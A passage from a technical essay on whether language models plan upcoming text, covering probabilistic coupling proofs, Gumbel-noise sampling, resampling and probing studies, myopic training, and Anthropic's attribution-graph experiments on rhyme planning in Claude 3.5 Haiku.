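In the example, "dark" gets $0.7 \times 0.8 + 0.3 \times 0.1 = 0.59$. Kocakir and Ugurdag used this principle to explain why their number-guessing host without a secret matched the honest one.

Computer scientists have worked out how to use the principle in formal proofs about programs. *Asynchronous Probabilistic Couplings in Higher-Order Separation Logic* (Gregersen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2023) starts with two small programs that no surrounding program can distinguish. The eager one flips a coin immediately and returns a function that gives the result whenever it is called. The lazy one returns a function that flips the coin on the first call, stores the result, and gives it again on later calls.

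The usual way to prove such an equivalence is coupling, which means pairing each random draw in one program with a draw in the other and reasoning as if the two came out the same. The usual coupling rules need both programs to reach the paired draws at the same moment, but here the eager program flips its coin long before the lazy one does. Gregersen and colleagues solve this with a presampling tape, a list of future results attached to the program's state. When a random instruction labelled with a tape runs, it takes the first result from the tape, or draws afresh if the tape is empty. Only a step in the proof can put results on a tape, not an instruction in the program.

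The proof pairs the eager program's flip with a step that writes the same result $b$ onto the lazy program's tape. From then on, either $b$ is on the tape and the lazy program has stored nothing, or the lazy program has stored $b$. Both functions therefore return $b$ on every call. *Almost-Sure Termination by Guarded Refinement* (2024) uses the same technique and describes the theorem that justifies it, which is that filling tapes in advance does not change how the program behaves.

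A tape, like a prophecy variable, gives a proof access to a future result. But Gregersen and colleagues show that ordinary prophecy variables lead to false conclusions when combined with coupling. Take a program that flips two fair coins, $x$ and $y$, and returns *true* only if both come up *true*, which happens a quarter of the time. A prophecy variable predicts $y$. If the prediction is *true*, the result will equal $x$, so the proof pairs $x$ with the flip of a single fair coin. If the prediction is *false*, the result will be *false*, so the proof pairs $y$ with that coin, which then comes up *false* as well. The two results agree in both cases, which seems to prove that the program behaves like one fair coin. The mistake is that the choice of which flip to pair depended on the value of $y$. Tapes prevent this because the labels in the program fix in advance which instruction reads which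 tape.

One of the rules for filling tapes is no longer valid when programs combine random draws with unspecified choices, such as the order in which processes run. *Contextual Refinement of Higher-Order Concurrent Probabilistic Programs (Extended Version)* (2025) gives a counterexample in which the proof draws a coin's result onto a tape in advance and then sets an unspecified choice to match it. The randomised register in the previous section had a similar problem, since the scheduler could arrange for a coin flip to affect a read that had already begun.

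This work applies to language models by analogy, and the couplet is a harder case than the eager and lazy programs, which make the same coin flip at different times. The two couplet programs make different draws, one starting with a 0.70 chance and the other with a 0.59 chance, and only their complete lines come out equally often. By the analogy, an account can describe an open rhyme as chosen early and still get the probabilities right, as long as it draws the rhyme from the right distribution and nothing reacts to the rhyme before the text reveals it.

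### Noise drawn before the first word

We can also make a language model's own draws in advance with the Gumbel-max trick, a method for sampling from a softmax. Before generation starts, we draw a random number $U_t(i)$ for every position $t$ and every token $i$ in the vocabulary. Each number is $-\ln(-\ln u)$, where $u$ is a separate uniform random number between 0 and 1. At position $t$, with scores $z_i$ and a temperature of 1, we choose the token with the largest $z_i + U_t(i)$.

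This picks token $i$ with exactly its softmax probability, because $e^{-(z_i + U_t(i))}$ has the same distribution as the waiting time for an event that occurs at rate $e^{z_i}$. The largest total $z_i + U_t(i)$ gives the shortest waiting time, and event $i$ happens first with probability $e^{z_i}/\sum_j e^{z_j}$.

In the couplet, we can use the log probabilities as scores. Suppose the noise for the adjective is 0.2 for "dark" and 0.9 for "bright". The totals are $-0.53 + 0.2 = -0.33$ and $-0.89 + 0.9 = 0.01$, so the adjective is "bright". If the noise for the rhyme is 1.1 for "night" and 0.3 for "light", the totals after "bright" are about 0.03 and $-0.12$, so the line ends in "night". Given this noise, that ending was already determined before the model wrote the line's first word.

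*Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (Ravfogel, Svete et al., 2024) uses the trick to split a language model into a deterministic part and independent noise. The model, the prompt and the noise together then determine the text, and therefore every $V$. The rhyme has 0.88 bits of entropy given the prompt alone, and zero given the prompt and all the noise. As with a random seed, the network never receives the noise, so its hidden states don't determine which rhyme is coming. We can describe any variable in any model as fixed in advance in this way, so the description is not evidence of planning.

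The noise isn't unique either. Another standard sampling method lines up the tokens along the interval from 0 to 1, each with a length equal to its probability, and picks the one that a uniform random number lands on. In the earlier example, the prefix "The dog chased" has probabilities of 0.66 for "cat", 0.24 for "ball" and 0.10 for "car". If the tokens are in the order cat, ball, car, a random number that gave "cat" could give "ball" at twice the temperature, but not "car". If "car" comes first and "cat" second, it could give "car". Both orders produce the same distribution of texts at any given temperature. Ravfogel and colleagues accept that their choice of Gumbel noise needs a separate justification, and cite its simplicity and its long use in models of human choice.

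With the noise held fixed, researchers can ask what a sentence would have been if the model had been different. A text shows only which token was chosen at each position, so Ravfogel and colleagues sample noise that is compatible with those choices and run the altered model with it. In one test, they edited GPT2-XL to place the Louvre in Rome. The edit should not have changed 500 sentences that continued randomly chosen Wikipedia openings, but replaying their noise through the edited model gave sentences that differed from the originals by 10–15% in edit distance. They also replayed 75 sentences that put the Louvre in Paris, and 45.4% of the new versions still mentioned Paris. More recently, *Gumbel Machine* (2026) used recovered noise to control how closely a generated variant of a student's writing resembles the original.

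Draxler, Will and colleagues (2025), in *Parallel Token Prediction for Language Models*, built models that take the random numbers used for sampling as input. They prove that each future token is a deterministic function of the prefix and the random numbers up to that token, so a network that receives them can in principle produce a whole passage in one pass. In practice, the network's capacity limits how many tokens it can predict at once. Their trained model proposed several tokens at a time for a larger model to check, which made generation 2.4 times as fast, with 4.2 tokens accepted per step on average. *Parallel Language Models via Variational Decoding* (2026) also feeds in random inputs for all positions at once, but trains the network that interprets them together with a second network that infers them from text.

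In these models, a rhyme word could already be fixed at the start of the line, and the hidden states could contain it. An ordinary language model differs only in when it receives the outcome of each draw. Draxler and colleagues also prove that if the network is given the random numbers for all earlier tokens but not the next one, its correct prediction for the next token is exactly the ordinary model's distribution.

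### Estimating when a variable settles

We can rarely compute the entropy of $V$ exactly, because there are too many continuations. The usual method is to stop at a prefix, sample $S$ continuations, and count how often each value of $V$ occurs. Repeating this at every position shows how the distribution changes as the text grows.

If the true probability of a value is $p$, the standard error of its share among $S$ samples is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/S}$, or about 9 percentage points for $p = 0.5$ and $S = 30$. Two continuations with different values prove that $V$ is open. No number of samples can prove that $V$ is settled, because even if 30 continuations all end in "night", another ending could still have a probability of nearly 10%. With 1,000 continuations, that probability could still be up to about 0.3% (both limits are at 95% confidence).

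In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) applied the method to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on seven tasks, with 30 items from each. For every item they generated a base text by greedy decoding. At each position they considered up to ten next tokens, each with a probability of at least 5%, sampled 30 continuations from each, and weighted the outcomes by the model's probabilities. This took about a million tokens per item. They then used a statistical model to look for positions where the distribution of final answers changed abruptly.

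| Task | Items with at least one abrupt change |
|---|---|
| Tracking coin flips | 0% |
| Writing a story with one of two given endings | 7% |
| School mathematics problems (GSM8k) | 27% |
| Algebra questions (AQuA) | 30% |
| Questions that combine several facts (HotpotQA) | 32% |
| Multiple-choice knowledge questions (MMLU) | 43% |
| Joining the last letters of names | 63% |

In one HotpotQA item, the model had to identify an actress from her date of birth. The correct answer, Robin Tunney, was the most probable until token 34, where the base text named Mia Sara. After that, nearly every continuation gave Mia Sara as the final answer, although the model's confidence in that answer had been only about 40% at the first token. The name's effect is unsurprising because it stated the choice outright. A GSM8k item had a less obvious fork. After the words "weekly consumption", an opening bracket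 made \$3,528 the most probable answer, while the word "by" made \$504 the most probable.

Bigelow and colleagues suggest that people usually hold an intention before they speak, whereas language models may "truly decide what to say next on the fly". In their data, both answers were still possible just before the bracket, so the hidden states at that point can't have contained the final answer in every run. But they could have contained both candidates, with the bracket determining which one the model gave. Resampling shows what is determined, not what the model represents or uses.

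Thirty samples per branch also leave a good deal of noise. *Forking Fast* (Bigelow, Zur and colleagues, 2026) repeated the analysis on 100 multiple-choice questions with Llama-3-8B-Instruct and a reasoning model of the same size, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. It used 200 samples for each possible next token or sentence, and 1,000 for two of the questions, for a total of 1.77 billion tokens. With more samples, most of the small fluctuations disappeared, leaving long stretches in which the distribution was flat or drifted slowly, separated by a few sharp forks. The differences between independent sets of samples shrank in proportion to $1/\sqrt{S}$, where $S$ is the number of samples, as expected from sampling noise alone. Many small movements in low-sample curves are therefore probably not decisions. The results cover two fairly small models, five possible outcomes and short texts, and may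 not apply to poems or long agent runs.

$V$ can also be less exact than a final answer, such as an idea in the model's reasoning. *Thought Branches* (2025) tests whether such an idea survives when the sentence that expresses it is resampled. Its resilience score is the number of rounds of resampling before no close match to the sentence turns up. An idea with a high score may be nearly settled even though its wording is not yet fixed.

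In Ri and colleagues' study, $V$ is whether the model refuses or complies with a request. They tested four open models with between 7 and 20 billion parameters on harmful and harmless prompts. For each prompt they sampled eight reasoning traces, cut each one at 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of its length, and sampled eight final responses from each cut. Disagreement among the responses from a cut can be measured by $4q(1-q)$, where $q$ is the share of refusals. This is 0 when all the responses agree and 1 when they split evenly. At the 20% cut, the average was below 0.2 in every model. An average of about 0.19 could come from a 95-to-5 split after every cut, or from even splits after about a fifth of the cuts and fixed outcomes after the rest.

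They also found that a probe on the hidden state at the first reasoning token could predict the eventual outcome. Given one response that ended in refusal and one that ended in compliance, the probe scored the refusal higher 84% to 95% of the time. This doesn't show that the outcome of any single prompt was settled before the reasoning began. Suppose half the prompts lead to refusal 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time. A probe that detected only which half a prompt belongs to would score 90% on the same measure, even though no prompt's outcome would be settled. The test with repeated responses from the same prefix is better evidence.

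Curves that track the probability of a text's actual ending can also mislead, because selecting texts by their ending makes the average rise. In the couplet, the average probability of "night" after the adjective is $0.59 \times 0.95 + 0.41 \times 0.34 = 0.70$, the same as before the adjective. If we look only at lines that do end in "night", 80% of them contain "dark", and the average becomes $0.8 \times 0.95 + 0.2 \times 0.34 \approx 0.83$. *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning* (2026) proves a similar result for partly written solutions. Among those that go on to reach the right answer, each token raises the chance of reaching it on average. We should therefore expect the late-choice program to produce a rising curve too.

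Some researchers save computation by making the model answer at once instead of sampling continuations. Okcu and colleagues did this at 98,310 points in the reasoning behind 1,276 grid moves, sampled at a temperature of 0.7. The average probability of the eventual move rose from 0.35 in the first tenth of the reasoning to 0.92 in the last quarter. They counted the model as committed once its preferred move stopped changing, which happened at a median of 49% of the way through, after an average of six switches.

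Commitment in this sense is a prophecy-like variable. Whether the preference will change again depends on tokens the model hasn't yet sampled, so the hidden states at the halfway point could not show that that switch was the last one. Even in the final tenth of the reasoning, the preferred move changed between consecutive tested points 1.9% of the time. Measuring how likely the preferred move still was to change at the halfway point would require sampling many continuations from there.

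## Can later tokens be read from present hidden states, and what does that show?

In *Future Lens*, Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) tested how much upcoming text they could recover from a single hidden state of GPT-J-6B, an open model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers. For example, the model continues "Madison Square Garden is located in" with "New York City". They asked whether the hidden state at "in" already encodes "York", before "New" has appeared.

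They compared four methods. The first two were linear maps trained on hidden states. One predicted scores for the later token directly, and the other predicted the later token's final-layer state, which the model's output layer then converted into scores. The third method patched the hidden state into a run on an unrelated prompt, such as "Hello! Could you please tell me more about", and let that run continue. The fourth did the same but replaced the unrelated prompt with ten vectors trained to bring the information out.

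The trained prompt worked best. At some layers it recovered later tokens more than 48% of the time, compared with 20.1% for a baseline that used only counts of adjacent tokens. Its accuracy peaked in the middle layers, whereas the immediate next token was easiest to read at the last layer. The tests covered at most four tokens ahead.

The design makes these results look somewhat stronger than they are. The patching methods received the true tokens in between, so a test for "York" supplied the hidden state and then the word "New". The tests also used only positions where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly, and text there is probably more predictable than usual. Accuracy on the token after next rose from 26% when the model's confidence was below 30% to 95% when it was above 90%, as we would expect if the method recovers a forecast. The forecast can also be wrong, as in the phrase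 "Marty McFly from", where some layers at "Marty" gave the surname "McDonough".

On general text, hidden states quickly become less useful for predicting tokens further ahead. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) tested three models and found that linear probes trained to predict the token eight positions ahead did about as well as a baseline of overall token frequencies.

### Preparation or by-product?

*Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) considers two reasons why a hidden state might help predict later tokens. Under the pre-caching hypothesis, the model computes something now that is useful only for later predictions. Under the breadcrumbs hypothesis, the best features for predicting the next token also happen to help with later ones.

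Ordinary training leaves room for both. Let $\theta_i$ be the weights as used at position $i$, and $\ell_j$ the prediction error at position $j$. The gradient, which determines how training adjusts the weights, is

$$\nabla_\theta\,\ell = \sum_i \sum_{j \ge i} \nabla_{\theta_i}\,\ell_j.$$

The terms with $j = i$ improve position $i$'s own prediction, while those with $j > i$ train it to store information that later positions can use. Wu and colleagues removed the $j > i$ terms, a method they call myopic training. A myopic model can still attend to earlier positions, but those positions were never trained to help later ones. The myopia gap, the difference in error between myopic and ordinary models, measures how much pre-caching helps.

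They first built a task that needs pre-caching. Each position $n$ receives a random number $x_n$ and a coin $z_n$ that comes up 1 with probability $p$. The network must output

$$y_n = \begin{cases} \sum_{i=1}^{10} \sin(10\,x_{n-i}) & \text{if } z_n = 1\\ x_n & \text{if } z_n = 0. \end{cases}$$

The value $\sin(10\,x_n)$ is of no use at position $n$ but may be needed at any of the next ten positions. Computing ten sines at once is hard for a two-layer network, but it can easily compute one at each position and add them up later. With $p = 0.1$, ordinary training reached a normalised error of 0.016 and myopic training reached 0.97, while always answering zero gives 1.26. Linear probes found $\sin(10\,x_n)$ in the ordinary model's first layer at position $n$. The probes could not have computed the sine from $x_n$, because the two have almost no linear relation.

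With $p = 0.01$, there is a 90% chance that no later position will use a given sine. The ordinary model still computed it, and its error was 0.096, compared with 1.10 for the myopic model. So a network can prepare a value from an input it has already received, without any information about the later coin flips that determine whether the value will be used. A language model could likewise prepare information useful for both "night" and "light" before the rhyme is chosen, so pre-caching is compatible with a late-choice program.

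The gap between the ordinary and myopic models was small on natural language. Wu and colleagues trained the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2 from scratch on 4.6 million passages of up to 64 tokens. The ordinary model's error was 3.28 and the myopic model's was 3.40, while a version that received nothing from earlier positions had an error of 5.33. The myopic model kept about 94% of the benefit of context. In another test, a network that received the ordinary model's earlier states but was trained only for the next token had an error of 3.26. By this measure, training for later tokens raises the ordinary model's error on the current token by only 0.02.

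These results favour the breadcrumbs explanation for small models. Wu and colleagues also trained Pythia models with 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and the gap grew with size from 70 million parameters upward. Today's leading models are far larger, so they may well pre-cache more, though the experiment doesn't show how much. Passages of 64 tokens also leave little room for long-range preparation.

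### Two reasons for a weak signal

However a model comes by its information about later text, the prefix sets a limit on it. Mutual information, written $I$, is the average reduction in uncertainty about one quantity from learning another. Since the hidden states $h_{\le t}$ are a function of the prefix,

$$I(h_{\le t}; V) \;\le\; I(x_{\le t}; V) = H(V) - H(V \mid x_{\le t}),$$

where the last term is an average over prefixes. In the couplet example, the adjective gives about 0.33 bits of information about the rhyme, so no probe on the hidden states after it can extract more than that on average. A weak signal may mean that the later text is still open. It may also mean that the prefix has settled the text but the network hasn't yet computed it, or that the method of reading is too crude.

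Ustaomeroglu and colleagues measured mutual information between hidden states in small models they had trained. They avoided ordinary probes because a probe trained to predict an answer may itself learn to compute the answer. Instead, they trained separate networks to compress hidden states into a limited set of codes, without showing them the answers. One code summarised the states over the whole prefix, and another summarised the final-layer state at each later token. They estimated the mutual information from how often the codes occurred together.

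In one task, the model continued sentences from an artificial grammar, and the shared information had fallen to about a fifth of its initial value ten tokens ahead. In the other, the prompt listed a graph's edges in random order, and the model had to write a path from a fixed start to a fixed goal. On paths of four nodes, the prefix code carried more information about the second intermediate node than about the first. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues liken this to working backwards from the goal.

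They describe the results for the grammar as largely myopic, but at least part of the decay could occur because the grammar allows many continuations and each sampled token narrows them down. In the path task, by contrast, the prompt leaves only a few correct answers.

Each graph in fact had two correct paths and one decoy, with no shared nodes along the way. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues looked at problems that the model solved and compared the path it didn't write with the decoy:

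| Task and training | Information about the unused path, relative to the decoy | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Four-node paths, next-token training | 7.60 | 92% |
| Four-node paths, multi-token training | 6.29 | 88% |
| Six-node paths, next-token training | 1.45 | 60% |
| Six-node paths, multi-token training | 1.82 | 85% |

Multi-token training rewards a model for predicting several upcoming tokens at once. All four ratios are above 1, so the hidden states distinguish an unused correct path from a wrong one. This is compatible with the choice still being open.

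*Before the Choice* (2026) lists three explanations for such signals. The hidden state may encode the relations in the environment, here the edges of the graph; the model may have computed where the alternatives lead; or the decoder may have learned to reconstruct them. The third is less likely for Ustaomeroglu and colleagues' codes, since they didn't train the compression networks to find paths. Their measurements don't distinguish between the first two.

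### When a settled answer is still unreadable

*How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) provides a clear case of the second explanation for a weak signal. The researchers probed the hidden states of Qwen3-32B and a 7-billion-parameter model they had trained on the tasks, during written reasoning on twelve tasks. For each layer, they trained a small adapter to transform the hidden state so that the model's own output layer would give the final answer or an upcoming token.

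In their Parity task, the model must say whether a given digit appears an even or odd number of times in a sequence. The prompt contains the whole sequence, so the correct answer is already fixed, and a model that counts reliably will always reach it. But after the task-trained model had counted all the digits except the last, the probe gave its eventual answer a probability of only 0.51, which is chance. After the last digit, the probability was 0.97. For Qwen3-32B, it rose similarly, from 0.51 to 0.94. So a variable can be settled, or nearly settled, for hundreds of tokens before a probe can find it. Here the network probably hadn't yet done the computation, since the models' answers on this task were close to random without written reasoning.

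On general knowledge questions, by contrast, the probe could often pick up the eventual answer within the first few reasoning tokens. Xu and colleagues regard this early signal as a rough "gist" rather than the result of a worked-out plan. On almost every task, answers read from this signal were less accurate than those the model gave when told to answer without reasoning.

The gist was still useful as a forecast. When the probe made a high-confidence prediction within the first five tokens, Xu and colleagues stopped the reasoning and had Qwen3-32B answer directly. This cut the reasoning short on 16.2% of the questions in one common-sense test and 12.4% in a broad knowledge test, and lowered accuracy across all the tasks by 0.03 percentage points.

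They also tried to predict the reasoning text itself. For the next two tokens, the correct token was among the probe's top five guesses more than half the time. Accuracy then generally declined up to the eighth token, the furthest they tested, though it stayed higher on tasks such as Parity, where the reasoning follows a regular pattern. Early hidden states also predicted the total length of the reasoning on Parity, but a longer sequence takes longer to count, so the probe could have relied on input length alone. The predictions were poor on a task where the probe couldn't rely on input length because the length of the reasoning depended on the path between two points in a graph.

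### Reading the next paragraph

Recovering exact tokens may be too strict a test, since a model could represent a topic without having fixed its wording. In *Parascopes*, Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025) tried to recover whole paragraphs from the hidden states at the blank line before each one. They mainly used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, sampled at a temperature of 0.3.

One method patched the states from every layer into an otherwise empty prompt and let the model write. The other used a linear map to predict a vector for the next paragraph, which a separate system, SONAR, decoded into text. Pochinkov and colleagues scored each result by the cosine similarity between its embedding, a vector that represents the text's meaning, and that of the real paragraph. Identical texts score 1.

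| Source of the paragraph | Average similarity to the real one |
|---|---|
| Empty prompt | 0.20 |
| Patched hidden states | 0.43 |
| Empty prompt plus the paragraph's first five tokens | 0.50 |
| Linear map and SONAR | 0.55 |
| Fresh sample from the full context | 0.82 |

The hidden states at the blank line were thus about as informative as the first five tokens of the paragraph. Even a second sample from the same full context scored only 0.82 (last row), because the wording varies by chance.

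The information was mostly about the subject. In ratings by another language model, 76% of the linear method's paragraphs were in at least a related general domain, but only 3% were moderately detailed matches. For patching, the figures were 43% and 15%. When Pochinkov and colleagues tried to decode an outline of the entire response from the end of the prompt, they recovered little beyond its general subject.

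Pochinkov and colleagues also examined when the next topic becomes readable, using Gemma-2-9B and twenty pairs of topics. Similarity to the second topic averaged 0.12 before the blank line, 0.48 at the blank line and 0.65 just after it. They take this as moderate evidence that the model attends mainly to the paragraph it is writing. However, they let the model continue from the patched state, and a state from the middle of a paragraph will lead to more of the same paragraph. That state could contain the next topic even if the model doesn't go on to write about it. They also warn that failing to decode a plan doesn't rule one out, and that a complex probe may infer a plan that isn't there.

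### Predicting attributes of the whole response

Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, trained probes on the hidden states that produce the first token of a response. The probes had to predict one of six attributes:

- the length of the response;
- the number of reasoning steps;
- the animal that would appear in a story;
- the option the model would choose after explaining its reasoning;
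- whether its answer would be correct;
- whether its verdict on a factual claim would match the truth.

Dong and colleagues tested four chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and their base models. The probes beat chance on all six attributes, even when trained on one dataset and tested on another. Within each model family, larger models gave better results. The researchers treat successful prediction as planning by definition.

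All the responses came from greedy decoding, so the prompt had already determined every attribute, and the experiment couldn't distinguish a firm choice from a narrow preference. A probe could also succeed by using information about the prompt, such as the difficulty of a mathematics problem. Harder problems tend to need more steps and produce more wrong answers, so difficulty would help predict both. Testing on a second dataset wouldn't rule this out, because the same relation would probably hold there.

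Dong and colleagues also applied their probes during the response. Accuracy was high at first, dipped in the middle and recovered towards the end. They suggest that the model starts with an overview, then concentrates on local wording, and later returns to the larger plan. A settled variable stays settled, so the dip can't mean that the choice became less fixed. It may mean that the representation weakened or changed form. Alternatively, the probes may work less well on states from the middle of a sentence because they were trained only on states from the end of the prompt.

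Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, tested whether the model uses the information behind the story result. They gave models the first sentence of a children's story and asked for one more sentence that introduced a new animal. They kept only the examples with the four most common animals, which usually left at least 600. On Llama-3-8B, which Dong and colleagues had also used, Hanna and Ameisen's probe reached an F1 score of 0.6 to 0.7. (F1 measures classification accuracy, and guessing among four equally common animals would score about 0.25.) Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B came close to 0.6, and the other Qwen3 models stayed below 0.5.

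They then paired prompts that led to different animals. At the last token of one prompt, they replaced the hidden states at every layer with those from the other. If the choice of animal depended on what the probe had read there, the story should have switched to the other prompt's animal. It switched in under 10% of cases in every model tested, and in most cases the animal didn't change.

So the states at that position carried enough information to predict the animal, but replacing them rarely changed it. Later tokens could still attend to the rest of the original prompt, which may also have carried information about the animal, so the experiment doesn't rule out a choice stored across several positions. Hanna and Ameisen doubt that there was a plan at all, because the words before the animal were usually too generic to point to a particular one. For example, one continuation introduced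 "a small, curious fox", but the same adjectives would fit many other animals.

### What can a successful probe miss?

Hanna and Ameisen give a simple example of decoding without planning. A model that has written 0, 2, 4, 6 will write 8, 10 and 12 next, and a probe could probably predict all three. The model only needs to add two each time. The information needed to extend the sequence is present, but no earlier number depends on a representation of 12.

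A model also doesn't necessarily use the information a probe finds. Dong and colleagues' probes predicted response length well, but the base models' own estimates barely correlated with the actual lengths, and most of the chat models did only slightly better. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) similarly notes that information about a future event in a story may reflect anticipation or may just help with the current prediction. It therefore reports how well probes decode future events separately from what happens when steering changes the events in a story.

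Even when a model uses a representation of a later word, the representation may not affect the words before it. Hanna and Ameisen distinguish forward planning, in which a representation causes a particular later word, from backward planning, in which it also shapes the words in between to fit that word. After "The capital of Texas", a representation of "Austin" might cause the model to write "Austin" two tokens later. The model would write "is" first whatever the capital was, so this would be forward planning only.

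None of this distinguishes a commitment to a later token from a forecast of it. Suppose a probe at the start of a line predicts the rhyme correctly 70% of the time. The rhyme could still be open after every prefix, with a 70% chance of being "night". Or every prefix could already settle it, as "night" for 70% of prefixes and "light" for the rest, while the probe doesn't distinguish the two groups and always gives "night" a probability of 0.7.

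The usual check on a probe's probabilities is calibration, which asks whether events given a 70% probability happen 70% of the time. Both probes pass. To tell the cases apart, we need to sample many continuations from each prefix separately and compare the shares with the probe's output for that prefix. If $r$ is the probability distribution that the probe gives, its average error in bits splits into two parts:

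$$\mathbb{E}\left[-\log_2 r(V \mid h)\right] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\left[H(V \mid x_{\le t})\right]}_{\text{openness}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\left[D\big(P(\cdot \mid x_{\le t})\,\|\,r(\cdot \mid h)\big)\right]}_{\text{probe's shortfall}}.$$

Here $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. The two cases compare as follows:

| | Rhyme open after every prefix | Rhyme settled after every prefix |
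|---|---|---|
| Probe's probability for "night" | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Accuracy of guessing "night" | 70% | 70% |
| Total error | 0.88 bits | 0.88 bits |
| Part due to openness | 0.88 bits | 0 bits |
| Part due to the probe | 0 bits | 0.88 bits |

A better probe could reduce the error to zero in the second case, but no probe could reduce it in the first, where the missing information doesn't exist until the model samples more tokens. Dong and colleagues' data can't distinguish the two cases, because greedy decoding gives only one response per prompt.

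Comparing a probe with resampled continuations says nothing about use, however. For that, a researcher would have to alter the representation and sample again.

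## Does Claude 3.5 Haiku choose its rhyme word before writing the line?

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues altered the representations of upcoming rhymes in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model that Anthropic released in October 2024, and sampled new lines. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), the researchers had set out to show that the model doesn't plan ahead. They expected it to write most of a line without regard to the rhyme, then pick a last word that both rhymed and made sense.

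### Making an attribution graph

To find the representations, the researchers used an attribution graph, a map of what influenced what inside the network on a single prompt. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes how to make one.

Besides attention, each layer of a transformer has a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which processes the information at each position separately. An MLP consists of many units called neurons. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to interpret. Ameisen and colleagues therefore train a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to reproduce the MLPs' outputs with a much larger set of units. Only about a hundred of these units are active at any one position. They call the units features and label them by looking at the texts that activate them. One feature might respond to the word "rabbit", and another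 to words that rhyme with "it".

If $x^{\ell}$ is the hidden state at layer $\ell$, the activations of that layer's features, $a^{\ell}$, and the transcoder's imitation of the MLP's output, $\hat{y}^{\ell}$, are

$$a^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}\!\left(W_{enc}^{\ell}\,x^{\ell}\right), \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{dec}^{\ell' \to \ell}\,a^{\ell'}.$$

The matrices $W$ contain trained weights, and JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero. Each feature reads from one layer, and the sum lets it contribute to the output of that layer and all later ones. Training penalises errors in the imitation and the use of too many features. The transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features.

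The imitation is far from perfect. When the researchers replaced the MLPs of a smaller research model with its largest transcoder, the most likely next token stayed the same on only half of the test prompts, which excluded the easiest ones. To study a particular prompt, they therefore add correction terms, called error nodes, that supply whatever the transcoder missed. They also freeze the attention patterns (the weights that set how much each position draws on each earlier one) at their values from the original run. The corrected network then produces exactly the same output as the original on that prompt. Because the corrections guarantee this match, it doesn't show that the two networks reach the output in the same way.

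Freezing attention, along with some scaling factors, makes the direct effect of one feature on another a simple product. If feature $s$ has activation $a_s$ and its connection to feature $t$ has strength $w_{s \to t}$, it contributes

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\,w_{s \to t},$$

and the total input to $t$ is the sum of all such contributions. Starting from an output such as "rabbit", researchers can follow the largest contributions back to the words of the prompt. A full graph may have millions of connections, so they prune it. This typically removes nine-tenths of the nodes while losing about 20% of the behaviour that the graph explains. They then group similar features by hand.

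A graph made this way is a hypothesis about the original model. To test it, the researchers change features' activations in the original model and check whether the effects match those the graph predicts. Ameisen and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.72 between one feature's influence on another in the graph and the measured effect of switching the first feature off. They also found that the two networks' responses to a change differ more with each layer.

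### The carrot and the rabbit

The prompt asked for a rhyming couplet and gave the first line, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Under greedy decoding, the model's second line was "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

When Lindsey and colleagues traced the graph back from "rabbit", an important part of it led to the newline token between the two lines. Features at the word "it" activated features for words that rhyme with "it", and these activated features for "rabbit" and "habit" at the newline. Those fed into features at the end of the second line that promote "rabbit" as the next word. The "rabbit" and "habit" features seem to be the ordinary ones for those words, which are also active when the model reads them. The full graph also contained features for words with the "ab" sound of "grab".

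Lindsey and colleagues traced a second graph back from the word "like" to test whether the candidates also affect the middle of the line. In this graph, the "rabbit" features at the newline promote features that are active before phrases such as "like a", and these make "like" more probable. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features and let the model continue from "His hunger was", it wrote "a powerful habit". The representation therefore influences the words leading up to the rhyme as well as the rhyme itself, so the model plans backward as well as forward.

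They also made a series of changes at the newline and measured the results in two ways. In one test, the second line was already written up to "starving", and only its ending could change. In the other, the model wrote the whole second line afresh, 500 times for each change. Suppressing a feature meant setting it to a large negative multiple of its normal activation, usually minus ten. The "green" feature came from another poem. The most common endings were as follows:

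| Change at the newline | Ending after "like a starving" | Last word of a new line |
|---|---|---|
| None | rabbit 81%, habit 19% | habit 34%, it 34%, rabbit 22% |
| Suppress "rabbit" | habit 95%, rabbit 2% | it 44%, habit 26%, rabbit 2% |
| Suppress "rabbit" and "habit" | "crab, it" 7%, rat 6%, bandit 3% | it 30%, several others at 1% |
| Suppress both and inject "green" | green 17%, gremlin green 14%, rat's green 10% | green 73%, sheen 3% |
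| Suppress the "it" rhyme | jaguar 35%, cobra 21% | blabber 5%, grabber 4% |
| Suppress the "it" rhyme and inject an "ee" rhyme | chimpanzee 42%, flea 10% | glee 14%, see 5% |

The "green" results are the best evidence that the model writes toward the word. "Green" is an awkward way to end a line that already includes "like a starving", and the three endings in the table total 41%. When the model could write the whole line, the figure rose to 73%, even though the injection was a third as strong. The new lines led up to the word, as in "evaded the farmer, so youthful and green".

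The results for suppressing "rabbit" are less consistent. When the line was fixed up to "starving", nearly all the probability moved to "habit". If suppression had only removed "rabbit" when the model wrote the whole line, "habit" and "it" would each have risen from 34% to about 44%, because they would have shared what "rabbit" lost in proportion to their earlier odds. "It" rose to 44%, but "habit" fell to 26%, and that gap is too large to be chance with 500 samples. Perhaps the "rabbit" features also support "habit", for instance through the shared "ab" sound, or perhaps so large a change has side effects. According to Anthropic's summary for general readers, subtracting "rabbit" makes the model write a line ending in "habit". This is true of the single continuation above, but that ending became less common among the sampled lines.

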